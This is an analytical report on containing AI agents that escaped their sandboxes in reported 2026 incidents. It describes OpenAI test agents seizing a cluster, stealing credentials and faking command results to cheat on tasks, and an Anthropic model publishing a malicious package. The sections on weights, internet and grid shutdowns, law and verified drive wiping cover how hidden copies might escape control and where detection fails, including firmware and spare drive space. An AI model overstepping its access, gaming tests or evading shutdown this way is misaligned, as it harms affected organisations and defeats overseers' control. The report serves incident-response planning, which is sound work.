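Applying the previous section's four questions to this case gives an unsatisfying answer. Agents this capable could very probably have copied a file they could reach. They had a route out from 8 July, and OpenAI did not cut most connections until 20 July. Twelve days is long enough to send a one-terabyte file even at 10 megabits per second. OpenAI gives no total for outgoing data, and it lists detection of unusual data volumes among the changes it says it has made since the incident.

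The records are also imperfect. METR found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. All of the faked results were small and obvious tests. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough control to edit it. METR thinks material changes to the board were unlikely but could not rule them out.

The best evidence against an escaped copy is what the agents were trying to do. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It tagged 97 as wanting access to the program that would score their work, or information about it, and 89 as looking for solutions or other agents' records. Neither escape nor self-copying was among the motives it listed. This makes a deliberate attempt to copy the weights seem unlikely, at least up to 13 July. METR did not examine 19 July, when agents had the most access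 inside OpenAI, so we can infer little about that day. OpenAI could resolve much of the doubt by publishing how much data left the research environment between 8 and 20 July, and whether any of the 956 secrets gave access to the storage that held model weights.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, has said that the agents took over much of OpenAI's infrastructure. The technical report supports part of this claim. On 19 July, agents had administrator control of a cluster, so it is fair to say they took it over. They also had credentials for other services, including the security monitoring tool, and opened new connections from OpenAI's cloud to the internet.

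Russell's phrase "much of OpenAI's infrastructure" goes further than the published evidence. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) refers to "parts of OpenAI's internal research infrastructure", and the technical report says that customer data and products were unaffected. However, OpenAI is the only source for those limits and has an obvious interest in drawing them narrowly. It has not published what each stolen secret could give access to, so Russell may be closer to the truth than the report suggests.

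### Other incidents, and the pauses

Anthropic disclosed its own incidents on 30 July. The Decoder, citing METR, describes them as similar cases of agents leaving sandboxes to cheat on tasks. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that the tests were misconfigured and dated back to April, more than three months before the disclosure. One model, Mythos 5, published a malicious package in a public library of Python code, and 15 systems ran it. Removing the package prevents new installations but does not repair computers that have already run it, so the developer also has to find and warn their owners.

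The AI Security Institute was already recording what the agents did, so it could find the 19 out-of-scope actions described earlier by itself and list the accounts and materials left behind. At OpenAI, by contrast, the victim noticed the attack first. The length of the delay seems to depend less on how well the agents hid than on whether anyone had set out to watch them.

Later in the summer OpenAI began to pause work on whole groups of models. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) that prepares its latest models for release. The Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) that an agent in a training run got past a network filter on 20 September and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all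 other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools.

These pauses avoid the mistake OpenAI made in early July, when it repaired a server and restarted the tests two days later. A model without tools can write text but can't act on other computers, so the September pause removed the main danger, though a lot of research time was lost. The pause did not affect weights already in storage and would not affect a copy outside the company.

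### Deleting, keeping or using the original weights

Once every known instance has stopped, the developer still has the model's weights. It can delete them, store them securely for study, or keep using the model under restrictions.

Nobody can steal or restart a deleted file, and the developer doesn't have to guard it for years. But deletion only removes the copies the developer knows about, and it makes any other copy harder to deal with. Responders can still use a deleted file's fingerprint to find exact copies, but to recognise a copy that somebody has compressed or trained further, they would want the original for comparison. They would also want to run the original in isolation to see how a surviving copy might behave.

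Deleting a model also doesn't remove the cause of its behaviour. The agents that regained control on 19 July ran on a different model from the one behind the Hugging Face attack, but they also went beyond what they were allowed to do. A developer that deletes one model and trains the next in the same way may well get the same behaviour again, with less evidence for working out why.

OpenAI moved the research model's affected checkpoints to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began replacing the encryption keys. METR quotes OpenAI as saying that it "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the model "from research access". These steps greatly reduce the risk that the model will be restarted or stolen, provided that no agent can reach the storage or the keys.

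Because of the restriction, METR could not question the model responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use it either. METR has called for companies to investigate what motives drove such incidents and how training produced them, which is hard to do from transcripts alone. A model that nobody may run is safer than one in daily use, but the developer gets little benefit from keeping it. Unlike deletion, the restriction can be relaxed later.

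GPT-5.6 Sol took part in the attack but remains in use as a public product, and OpenAI relies on the safeguards around the released version. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the instructions and software used with its products reduced the model's tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. However, OpenAI measured this reduction on the kind of task that had already gone wrong, and a new kind of task might go wrong differently.

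METR also used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, because there was far too much text for three people to read. METR found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and could not exclude deliberate deception. Using a suspect model to investigate its own incident may be tolerable when it is suspected of cheating on tests, but its findings would deserve very little trust if it were suspected of protecting a hidden copy of itself.

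The case for continued use is strongest if the system may not be misaligned. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. OpenAI points to the test, in which no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. If broken tasks and missing safeguards caused the trouble, deleting the model would destroy something valuable without fixing either problem.

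That argument is a good one against deletion but a weaker one for returning to normal use. METR found that agents often recognised they were acting outside their task, but this very rarely stopped them. OpenAI found that the model increasingly probed out-of-bounds systems during one of its training runs. The agents may not have wanted to harm anyone, but they pursued an aim their developer did not intend, and OpenAI itself calls the behaviour misaligned.

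In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. One of its reasons was that some Claude models had taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement. A model that expects deletion after an incident may have more reason to resist or to copy itself beforehand, so a credible promise of preservation could make responding to an incident slightly safer. The promise doesn't require Anthropic to keep a model running, and it may not cover a prototype that only a few researchers have used.

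Locking the weights away looks like the best default. Several people would hold the keys, and investigators would have supervised access on machines with no network connection. Deletion makes more sense if the developer can't protect the weights, for example because agents or thieves still have access to its network. Withholding a model from customers is much weaker than either. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Cancelling a release does not by itself stop staff from running the model inside the company, and the research model behind the July attack was never meant for release.

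## Cutting off data centres, networks and power

Locking away the original weights does not stop a copy on somebody else's machine. To stop that copy without knowing where it is, responders need data centre owners, the companies that carry internet traffic, or power grid operators to switch off their systems. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), this works only if somebody notices the dangerous activity in time, traces it to components they can reach, and interrupts it without creating a greater hazard. A hidden copy is, almost by definition, one that responders cannot trace. They can compensate by switching off a larger area that probably includes the copy, but the larger the area, the more likely the shutdown is to become the greater hazard.

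### What an AI system depends on

Gruetzemacher's framework of May 2026 starts from at least five "survival dependencies" that an advanced AI system needs to survive and operate: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and the generation and distribution of power. They are listed roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm people, with power last because losing it would do the most harm. He thinks a system needs all five to function at global scale, but could keep going in one region with only some of them.

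Robots and factories matter mainly for a system that could manage without human maintenance staff. A running copy of a current model needs only chips, electricity and usually a network connection. A dormant copy needs none of these, because a drive keeps its contents without power. The measures in this section therefore affect only running copies.

The list also covers what responders should cut but not where. Gruetzemacher says in a footnote that his scheme does not assume anyone can identify the system or the infrastructure it uses, and that indiscriminate disruption may be necessary, "if not likely". He expects such disruption to cause much of the collateral damage.

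### Circuit-breakers and escalation

Gruetzemacher recommends different methods for accidental and adversarial loss of control. For accidents, he recommends circuit-breakers that engineers set up beforehand. These trip automatically at a chosen level and are easy to reset. Stock exchanges, for example, halt trading when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when a safety reading goes out of range. Circuit-breakers suit accidents because separating the systems involved may be enough to end the trouble. If a breaker is compromised, it should fail in the disconnected position.

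An adversary can adapt, for example by keeping its activity below the level that trips a circuit-breaker. Gruetzemacher therefore proposes borrowing escalation from nuclear strategy, with officials taking deliberate steps of increasing severity, each requiring more senior approval than the last. He thinks companies and regulators could install circuit-breakers now with fairly little political difficulty, whereas preparing to escalate requires national-security authorisation.

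The framework depends on knowing which kind of incident is under way, and Gruetzemacher concedes that he does not explain how to tell. The OpenAI incident is hard to classify. Hundreds of agents began coordinating with each other while trying to pass a test, which looks like an accident. But agents also found a new way out within two days of a repair, which is what responders would expect from an adversary. A circuit-breaker would probably have helped in either case. OpenAI plans one that ends a test when nobody answers an alert. On 19 July, it could have saved most of the five and a half hours between the alert and the first attempt to stop the tests.

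### Three classes of response

| Class | Against an adversary | For an accident |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0: no significant restriction of critical infrastructure | Closer monitoring, isolating particular systems, using other AI against the system | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, points where a person has to approve |
| 1: significant restriction | Splitting or shutting down networks, denying compute, coordinated international action | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, splitting national networks, emergency controls on compute |
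| 2: widespread emergency shutdown | Shutting down power and production | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, cutting infrastructure links across borders |

Class 0 covers anything up to a single data centre, so all of OpenAI's measures in July would probably fall within it. Gruetzemacher expects a sharp jump from there to Class 1. He doubts responders would ever need to restrict just two or three data centres, because a system that has got beyond one has probably spread to many. In Palisade's demonstration, a model copied itself across four countries in under three hours, which gives this some support, though the targets were easy.

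Class 2 would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. Gruetzemacher would reserve it for cases where people are about to lose all control of their future. He requires very high confidence in the evidence first, but says in a footnote that responders are unlikely to reach it quickly. He also thinks automatic triggers are a poor fit for Class 2, because a false alarm would itself be a catastrophe.

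Under his rule for choosing a class, the threshold for a measure should roughly match the damage the measure would do. If disconnecting a country's main cloud data centres for a week would cost $50 billion (an invented figure), a government should do it only if the incident involves about that much damage.

This rule is a sensible guard against overreaction, but it works badly for a recent escape if officials count only the damage already done. Gruetzemacher describes a "self-exfiltration window", a short period just after a capable system escapes, when it still depends on computers that responders can identify and has not yet set up backups. The system may have done no damage by then, and cutting it off would cause less disruption than it would later. Officials therefore also have to count the damage the system is likely to do next, which nobody can estimate with much confidence. Gruetzemacher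 already takes this approach with Class 2, which he would use before a disaster.

He cautions that the Class 1 measures assume the system relies on infrastructure the authorities can reach and control, whereas a sophisticated adversary may have spread itself over consumer devices. This caveat matters a great deal for hidden copies, but how far it applies depends on the size of the model. A trillion-parameter model runs very slowly on home computers, so for the largest systems the caveat mostly concerns stored copies. A 10 GB distilled model runs on one graphics card, and authorities have no practical way to switch off every computer with a graphics card.

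### Data centres and the grid

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research non-profit in Berkeley, makes the same distinction. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) say that shutting down an AI system is relatively straightforward if it is confined to data centres. They don't know whether shutdown is technically possible once the system has spread widely over personal computers. They say that identifying the hardware a rogue system is running on could be "very difficult or effectively impossible".

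Shutting down a large data centre can be technically simple but do a lot of harm, because the centre usually serves many customers. The operator can limit the harm by disconnecting one group of machines before a whole building, and by cutting the network before the power. Cutting the network first also preserves what is in memory, as on the developer's own machines.

Cutting a data centre's electricity from outside is a poor substitute for the operator's cooperation. Large data centres normally have batteries and diesel generators, so the chips may keep running after the surrounding homes and hospitals have lost power. Responders who have the operator's help don't need to cut the grid supply.

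A blackout also has to end, and a copy may start again when the machines do. Gruetzemacher suggests that responders who have cut the power but left the networks up could disconnect the networks before restoring power, so that containment continues with less harm. He also wants data centres to have a "safe mode" in which machines start up for diagnosis only. That would help with a copy that restarts automatically, unless the copy has tampered with the safe mode.

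Barnett and colleagues list some much cheaper measures that make it harder for a copy to spread. Cloud companies, online financial services and freelancing sites could verify their customers' identities, so that a copy could not easily rent hardware or earn money. A human accomplice with genuine documents would still pass these checks.

### The case for something drastic

In *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the US research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2025) considers which options might remain when local measures are not enough. He assumes that a rogue AI has spread around the world, or is about to, and that officials have already determined that it poses a likely, imminent and catastrophic risk to human well-being and to the continuity of the US government. No publicly known incident comes close to this scenario.

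Vermeer chose options that could have global reach and that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice. He examines a global internet shutdown, nuclear explosions high above the ground to damage electronics, and AI tools that would hunt the rogue system or compete with it for computers. He leaves out local measures such as cutting power to data centres, along with any attempt to deter or persuade the AI. He reaches three conclusions:

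- Existing technical tools may not offer an effective answer to a rogue AI that has spread globally.
- Coordination and planning before a crisis could make better options available, because quick action by one country is risky and probably insufficient.
- Since the tools are so weak, preventing such a crisis is all the more important.

Vermeer's first conclusion is persuasive for the case he describes, but it is bleaker than it would otherwise be because he excluded options that need allies or target one region. He thinks such measures are probably critical parts of an overall strategy, and says that where responders can identify specific targets, cutting power to a group of data centres or a region would likely be better than the nuclear option. His paper is therefore weak evidence against a narrow shutdown soon after an escape. Gruetzemacher was one of the paper's two peer reviewers, so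 his agreement with Vermeer is slightly weaker evidence than two independent findings would be.

### Switching off the internet

A shutdown would aim to stop a rogue AI from copying itself to new machines and its copies from working together. Vermeer looks at three ways to do this and finds that each depends on an assumption that is probably false.

The first way to shut down the internet is through routing. The internet consists of many separate networks, roughly 200,000 by Vermeer's figure, and each announces to its neighbours which addresses it can reach. Very large networks, known as Tier 1 providers, form the backbone. If all of them withdrew their routes at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. A government would need simultaneous control of most or all of these companies, but there is no published list of them, and Vermeer thinks most are probably outside the United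 States. Monitoring systems would also detect a disruption of this size and would probably start to reverse it automatically.

Even with that control, the plan fails if the AI can build fast routes through smaller and private networks, and Vermeer doubts that a very capable system could be prevented from doing so. The United States could instead direct only its own providers, which might isolate the country from the rest of the world. That would protect it from copies abroad but would not remove any copy already inside the country.

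Vermeer thinks shutting down the domain name system, which translates the names people type into the numerical addresses computers use, might be the more tractable option for the US government. At the top of the system are 13 root servers, which 12 organisations run through nearly 2,000 machines around the world. Nine of the 12 have their headquarters in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. The effect would be gradual because many other servers keep local copies of the records, but most lookups would probably fail after a day.

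But a program that has stored the numerical addresses doesn't need the names, and Vermeer points out that the naming system solves "a human problem". Shutting it down would cut people off from almost everything they use online, including the tools for finding the AI, while a capable AI might carry on with little trouble. This seems the worst trade-off of the three methods, although it is the most feasible.

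The remaining method is to disconnect equipment physically. Networks meet at exchange points. The Internet Society counts more than 1,500 active exchanges, and another database lists over 1,000 with more than one network connected. Submarine cables carry more than 99% of traffic between continents, by one industry estimate, and more than 600 were active or planned in early 2025. Traffic is so concentrated that losing a small share of these sites would disrupt most of it, but traffic would also be rerouted over other paths, including satellites, connections within countries and the private cables of large technology companies. Vermeer considers a complete physical shutdown impossible on any useful timescale.

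| Method | What a government would have to control | The assumption that probably fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Most or all Tier 1 providers at the same time, many of them foreign | The AI cannot build fast routes through smaller or private networks |
| Domain names | All 12 operators of the 13 root servers, nine of them in the US | The AI needs names, not just numerical addresses |
| Exchanges and cables | Hundreds of sites, thousands of workers and near-unanimous international agreement | Traffic cannot find another path |

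A partial shutdown that badly degraded the internet could still greatly slow the spread of a large model, but it would do little to stop existing copies from coordinating by text. At 1 megabit per second, the 1.05 TB file in the earlier examples takes about 97 days to send, compared with 2.3 hours at 1 gigabit per second. A 10 GB distilled model takes about 22 hours at the slower speed, and a page of text takes about 0.03 seconds. Gruetzemacher also thinks partial disruption has value, though he expects some spread to continue.

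### A contained copy still exists

Vermeer writes that a routing shutdown would "contain, but not eradicate, the rogue AI", and he says much the same of the other two methods. Removing the system would be a separate job, and people would have to organise it without the internet.

Losing the internet would hinder investigators, who use it to read logs in other countries, ask cloud companies about suspicious accounts, and send fingerprints of the weights to people who can search for them. A wide shutdown would therefore slow the search for hidden copies, which has to finish before the shutdown can safely end. Meanwhile, the harm from the shutdown would keep growing. Vermeer lists financial systems, traffic control, public safety and the control of critical infrastructure among the functions that depend on the internet, and Gruetzemacher thinks an outage lasting days could break supply chains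 on an unprecedented scale.

A copy could still exist even if searchers saw no sign of it during the shutdown. Gruetzemacher expects a contained AI to stay hidden and warns that people would be very tempted to restore service. A shutdown therefore mainly gives searchers more time, and it does this best when it is narrow enough that they can still use their own tools.

### Who did it

RAND has also tested how officials might choose between such measures. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, each designed to take two hours and held with different participants. The participants played members of the committee of senior officials that advises the US president on national security, in a scenario set 12 to 18 months ahead.

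In the first turn, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, with similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, intelligence now attributes the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. These agents are spreading through digital systems worldwide and have begun to take over factories.

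The participants' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was behind the attack.

| Suspected attacker | Response participants favoured |
| --- | --- |
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Cooperate with China quickly to lock down networks and stop the spread |

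Participants thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its help. A mistake in the first week could therefore rule out the cooperation that a global shutdown requires. All four groups wanted a faster way to attribute attacks by AI agents.

They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The Hugging Face attack supports this approach, because Hugging Face shut the agents out without knowing whose they were, days before OpenAI traced them to its own test.

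Participants felt least prepared for shutdown. Every group questioned whether the United States could carry out a wide shutdown of systems that control physical equipment. They didn't know which systems were most at risk, which they could turn off separately, or how to reach the companies that run them. In the second turn, their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. In one run, participants pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks officials needed to coordinate.

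The exercise provides little evidence about whether any of these measures would work, because its scenario began with the agents already spread worldwide. The groups were also small and differed in makeup. Of the roughly 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials, 11 of them in the fourth run. The third run had one official and 11 analysts, nine of them junior. Still, the dependence on attribution appeared in every run, and it results more from the choices themselves than from who took part.

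### Who could give the order

A government can sometimes stop a known company very quickly. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic on 12 June 2026 to bar all foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Axios, which Perez cites, reported that the company had 90 minutes to act. Access returned in stages, and Anthropic restored its public model worldwide on 1 July.

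That order relied on export controls and a company's compliance. It cut off users but did not require anyone to search for copies. No developer controls a hidden copy on rented or stolen hardware, so an order to stop it would have to go to a cloud, network or power company. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, finds that as of 4 October 2026 Congress had not enacted a federal regime for stopping AI systems. An executive order from June recognises the risks of AI agents but does not specify who may order a halt. State laws cover reporting, assessment and disclosure. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in July, has not become law.

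Rules elsewhere are not much more complete. The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems with a stop button or something similar, and a Korean law provides for the emergency shutdown of "intelligent information services". Perez surveyed 40 instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found that only seven had binding requirements about stopping. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what evidence to preserve or when operation may resume. When responders suspect a hidden copy, the missing rule on resuming may be the most serious gap, because they will face strong pressure to reconnect before they have finished searching.

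The survey covers AI-specific instruments. Older emergency powers over telecommunications or electricity may well apply to some of the same equipment, and a government in a crisis would surely try to use them. But arguing about whether they apply would take time, and the self-exfiltration window may last only hours.

More legal authority would not be enough by itself. Perez also had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, informational and economic harms mostly lacked a legal or institutional means of stopping the system, while incidents involving AI agents mostly lacked the technical capacity. The classification depends on how accurately the models read the incident reports, but the finding fits the experience of OpenAI, which had every right to stop its own agents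 but for weeks could not do so reliably.

Perez proposes a duty to maintain the ability to stop an agent at every site where somebody could halt it, and emergency authority to order interruptions at the infrastructure level. He would give regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence. He also wants safeguards for when a stop fails, because he thinks failure is normal in systems this complex.

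### Preparing to switch off

Several groups have begun to write the plans that RAND's participants wished they had. Gruetzemacher's survey of the field gives a short description of each:

- Two RAND papers from 2025 deal with preparedness. Somani and colleagues emphasise organisational readiness and coordination among the many parties involved. Boudreaux and colleagues make the case for starting to plan and outline the institutions that planning needs.
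- The loss-of-control playbook from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, sorts incidents into types. Gruetzemacher considers it thorough and more specific than other plans.
- The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has examined gaps in how the UK government governs the risk of losing control of AI. It has also proposed a framework in which the danger depends on whether a system is misaligned, whether it accepts correction and how much power it has.

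Gruetzemacher adds that officials will hesitate to order a shutdown if they expect it to kill people, so preparation should include food, medicine and backup power. He also wants energy systems to keep a physical, human-operated shutdown control that no cyberattack can bypass. He argues that such preparations might deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. This is speculation about how systems that don't yet exist would reason, but protecting food and medicine would be worthwhile even without a deterrent effect.

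MIRI's far more ambitious proposal, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), calls for an "Off Switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, for decades if necessary. A legitimate authority, such as the US government, the UN Security Council or a coalition of states, would need to control it. Barnett and Scher believe the current course of AI development probably leads to catastrophe, and they favour using the switch. They argue that people who disagree should still want the option, and that the switch could have several levels, including a first version that works only inside the United States.

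Many people who would accept a power to disconnect a data centre in an emergency would object to a system capable of halting a whole technology for decades. Barnett and Scher take some of these objections seriously. They ask how to keep such a system out of the hands of people trying to seize power, how to prevent a misaligned AI from using it to shut off other AI systems, and how many false alarms to tolerate. They also leave open who would be in the chain of command and whether a US president could legally order a halt tomorrow. They also ask whether responders have more than one independent way to shut off a particular data centre, a smaller question that an operator could settle with an afternoon's testing.

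Barnett and colleagues graded how ready the technology is for each part of such a system. They rated readiness high for tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres and restricting what runs inside them, meaning they saw no technological hurdles. They rated it low for chips that report their own location and for monitoring or restricting consumer computers. These grades are preliminary judgements from July 2025, but they are unsurprising. Governments could prepare now to cut off a copy running in a known data centre, but nobody has a working way to cut off one on a home computer.

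## Wiping, replacing or destroying the hardware

Cutting the power stops a copy from running but leaves its file on the drive. To remove the file, somebody has to erase the drive, or replace or destroy the machine. These measures can work very well on a machine responders have in front of them, but they do nothing about one nobody has found.

### The options for one machine

| Measure, from least to most assurance | What it achieves | What it leaves open |
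| --- | --- | --- |
| Delete the files | The computer no longer lists the copy | The data stay on the drive until something overwrites them |
| Wipe the storage | New data replace the old, or the drive erases itself | Parts of the drive that ordinary software can't reach, and software stored elsewhere in the machine |
| Rebuild from trusted software | A clean operating system and clean programs on a wiped drive | Altered firmware, and whatever flaw or stolen password let the agent in |
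| Replace the device | New storage and new firmware | Backups and settings carried over from the old device |
| Destroy the device | Nobody can start it or read it again | Every other machine |

Deleting files is the weakest option because it usually removes only the index entry that records where a file is stored. Ordinary recovery programs can often restore the file.

For stronger measures, US government agencies follow guidance from NIST. Chandramouli and Hibbard (2025), in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization*, define sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". The final version came out in September 2025 and replaced one from 2014. The public draft from July describes three methods:

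- **Clear** overwrites everything the user can address, or resets the device to its factory state. It protects against simple attempts to recover the data.
- **Purge** makes recovery infeasible even for an advanced laboratory, while usually leaving the drive fit for use. It includes the erase commands built into many drives.
- **Destroy** also makes recovery infeasible for a laboratory, and the device can never store data again.

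According to NIST (2025), the final version refers readers to other standards for nearly all the technical details.

The guidance is mainly meant to stop anyone, including a foreign government with an advanced laboratory, from reading a discarded drive. Responders to an AI escape mostly have an easier task, because fragments that only a laboratory could recover won't start running by themselves. Overwriting the whole drive is therefore usually enough to remove a copy, unless someone with such a laboratory wants the weights and could get hold of the drive.

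Chandramouli and Hibbard assume that an organisation knows where its information is. Locating it is outside their scope, though they warn that an organisation that skips this step will probably lose control of some of its media. Their guidance therefore doesn't cover the hard part of dealing with a hidden copy, which is finding it.

Even on a known drive, an overwrite may be incomplete. Many drives have more physical space than the computer can address, because spare cells extend their life. In an example from Chandramouli and Hibbard's draft, a drive has 1,024 GB of physical space but only 900 GB is available to the user, so old data may remain in the other 124 GB. Repeating the overwrite doesn't help much. Some organisations used to make as many as 39 passes, which Chandramouli and Hibbard tell them to avoid.

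A drive's own erase command can reach the spare cells, but responders have to trust that the manufacturer implemented it properly. NIST lists this kind of trust among the topics the final version addresses.

If a drive encrypts everything it stores, responders can destroy the key instead of the data. This is fast, and for cloud storage it may be the only option, because customers can't physically access the drives that hold their files. It works only if no other copy of the key exists. During the July incident, OpenAI's agents read 956 passwords and keys, so before relying on this method, responders would have to establish that none of them unlocked the drive.

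Physical destruction is also easy to get wrong. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can leave readable portions. The magnets used to erase older hard drives don't reliably erase flash memory. The draft advises against shredding or pulverising for all but the least sensitive data, because modern storage is dense. A 1 TB memory card is about the size of a fingernail, so a small fragment can hold gigabytes. Burning or melting the device leaves much less doubt that the data is gone.

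### Software in the firmware

Firmware is the software built into a component such as a motherboard, network card or drive. It runs before or beneath the operating system, and reinstalling the operating system normally leaves it untouched. In 2015 the security company Kaspersky reported that a hacking group it called Equation could rewrite the firmware of hard drives from many manufacturers, so that the group's code survived reformatting and reinstallation.

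Firmware chips are too small to hold the weights of a large model. A motherboard's firmware chip typically stores 16 to 64 MB, so the 1.05 TB file in the earlier examples is at least 16,000 times too big. But the chip could hold a small program that restores an agent's access or fetches a copy from elsewhere. Nobody has publicly reported an AI agent planting such a program in firmware. The agents that regained control of an OpenAI cluster on 19 July used key material and code left on a server, which is a much simpler method.

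Responders can read a firmware chip with outside equipment and compare its contents with the manufacturer's version. They shouldn't rely on the component to report its own contents, because altered firmware could return false data. A server has many components with firmware, so checking thousands of servers this way would take a long time. If responders have evidence of deep tampering and can't check a component this way, they should replace it.

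### Proving that a machine holds nothing else

After most kinds of wipe, responders depend on the machine's own report that it worked. A proof of secure erasure is a test that a dishonest machine should fail. A separate, trusted computer, called the verifier, runs it:

1. The verifier starts with the total amount of writable memory in the device.
2. It sends the device fresh random data of exactly that size. Random data can't be compressed, so the device can't save space by keeping a shorter version.
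3. The device stores the random data over everything it held before.
4. The verifier asks a question that the device can answer only if it still has all the random data.
5. If the answer is right, nothing old is left, because there was no room for it.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) traces the method to work by Perito and Tsudik in 2010. In their version, the device computes a fingerprint of the random data using a key, which is the last few bits to arrive. The device can't start computing the fingerprint until it has received everything, so it can't process the data piece by piece and throw each piece away.

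*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) formally defines an erasure method as secure if every successful run includes a moment when the verifier and the device store the same value, and that value is as large as the device's whole writable memory.

A device that keeps *k* bits of old data has no room for *k* bits of the random data, and its probability of reproducing them by chance is 1 in 2^*k*. For 100 bits (about 13 bytes), that is roughly 1 in 10^30.

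The verifier can also save time by asking only for the contents of randomly chosen locations. If a fraction *f* of the random data is missing, a verifier that checks *n* locations will find at least one gap with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. On a server with 15 TB of storage, a hidden 1.05 TB file would displace 7% of the random data, and checking 100 locations would expose it with a probability above 99.9%. A 10 GB distilled model would displace only 0.07%, so the verifier would need to check about 4,500 locations for a 95% chance of catching it.

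All of this assumes that the verifier knows how much memory the device has, and the spare cells in drives make that less certain. If 15 TB of usable storage had the same proportion of spare space as Chandramouli and Hibbard's example, there would be about 2 TB of it, enough for the whole file. Ordinary software can't store anything there, so this matters only if somebody has altered the drive's firmware.

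Another machine could also answer on the device's behalf. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* notes that every software-based method up to 2019 assumed that no outside attacker could interfere during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024) relaxes this assumption by having the verifier time the answers and reject any slow enough to have come from a distant machine. The verifier still has to know which device is answering, for example because somebody is standing in front of it.

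The proof also applies only to the time of the test. A device can receive another copy as soon as it reconnects to a network.

### Trying it on AI servers

Engineers have begun to adapt this method to AI hardware, mainly so that rival countries could check each other's data centres. *Memory Wipes*, samdorey's post from the engineering firm Amodo Design, describes experiments with servers that use Nvidia's H200 chips.

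Sending random data to a whole rack of servers, with about 500 TB to fill, would take two to three hours over a 400-gigabit connection. Amodo therefore has each device generate its own fill from a short random seed. But a dishonest device could then keep the seed, store something else in most of its memory and recompute each answer when asked. To prevent this, Amodo makes the values slow to recompute. It assigns each memory location *n* several "parent" locations *p₁* to *pₖ*, and fills it with

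L(*n*) = H(*n*, L(*p₁*), …, L(*pₖ*))

where H is a scrambling function whose output nobody can predict without calculating it. To recompute one missing value, the device first has to recompute a long chain of others, and the verifier sets a deadline that leaves no time for this.

The test is secure if *q* < γ, where *q* is the number of calculations a cheating device could do before the deadline and γ is the smallest number it would need. In Amodo's tests, the main processor did 40.9 million calculations a second. With a one-millisecond deadline, *q* is 40,900, which is below the 65,536 Amodo set for γ.

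Preparing the fill takes far more work than storing it, because most of the calculated values are used only to calculate later ones. Filling 130 GiB of memory as a single structure would have taken about 61 hours. Amodo split the memory into many smaller structures and calculated them in parallel, which was much faster. Based on those tests, samdorey estimates that filling all the working memory in one server tray with Nvidia's newer GB200 chips would take 43 minutes.

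Drives are much slower to fill. One advertised at 4,000 MB a second averaged about 160 MB a second when Amodo filled it completely, and 1 TB took about an hour and 35 minutes. At that rate, a GB200 system with 15 TB of drives would need more than 24 hours, though writing to several drives at once might shorten this.

The program that does the wiping must itself occupy a little memory. samdorey expects this to be under 1 GiB, about a thousandth the size of the trillion-parameter file and a tenth the size of a small distilled model. The test is therefore well suited to ruling out weights, but a small program left by an agent could still fit in that memory.

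Responders would also have to wipe connected machines at the same time. If they wiped them one by one, data could move from a machine they hadn't wiped yet to one they had. Network switches have memory too, and samdorey lists wiping it as an open problem. Responders could avoid much of this problem by disconnecting every machine first and reconnecting only those that had passed inspection.

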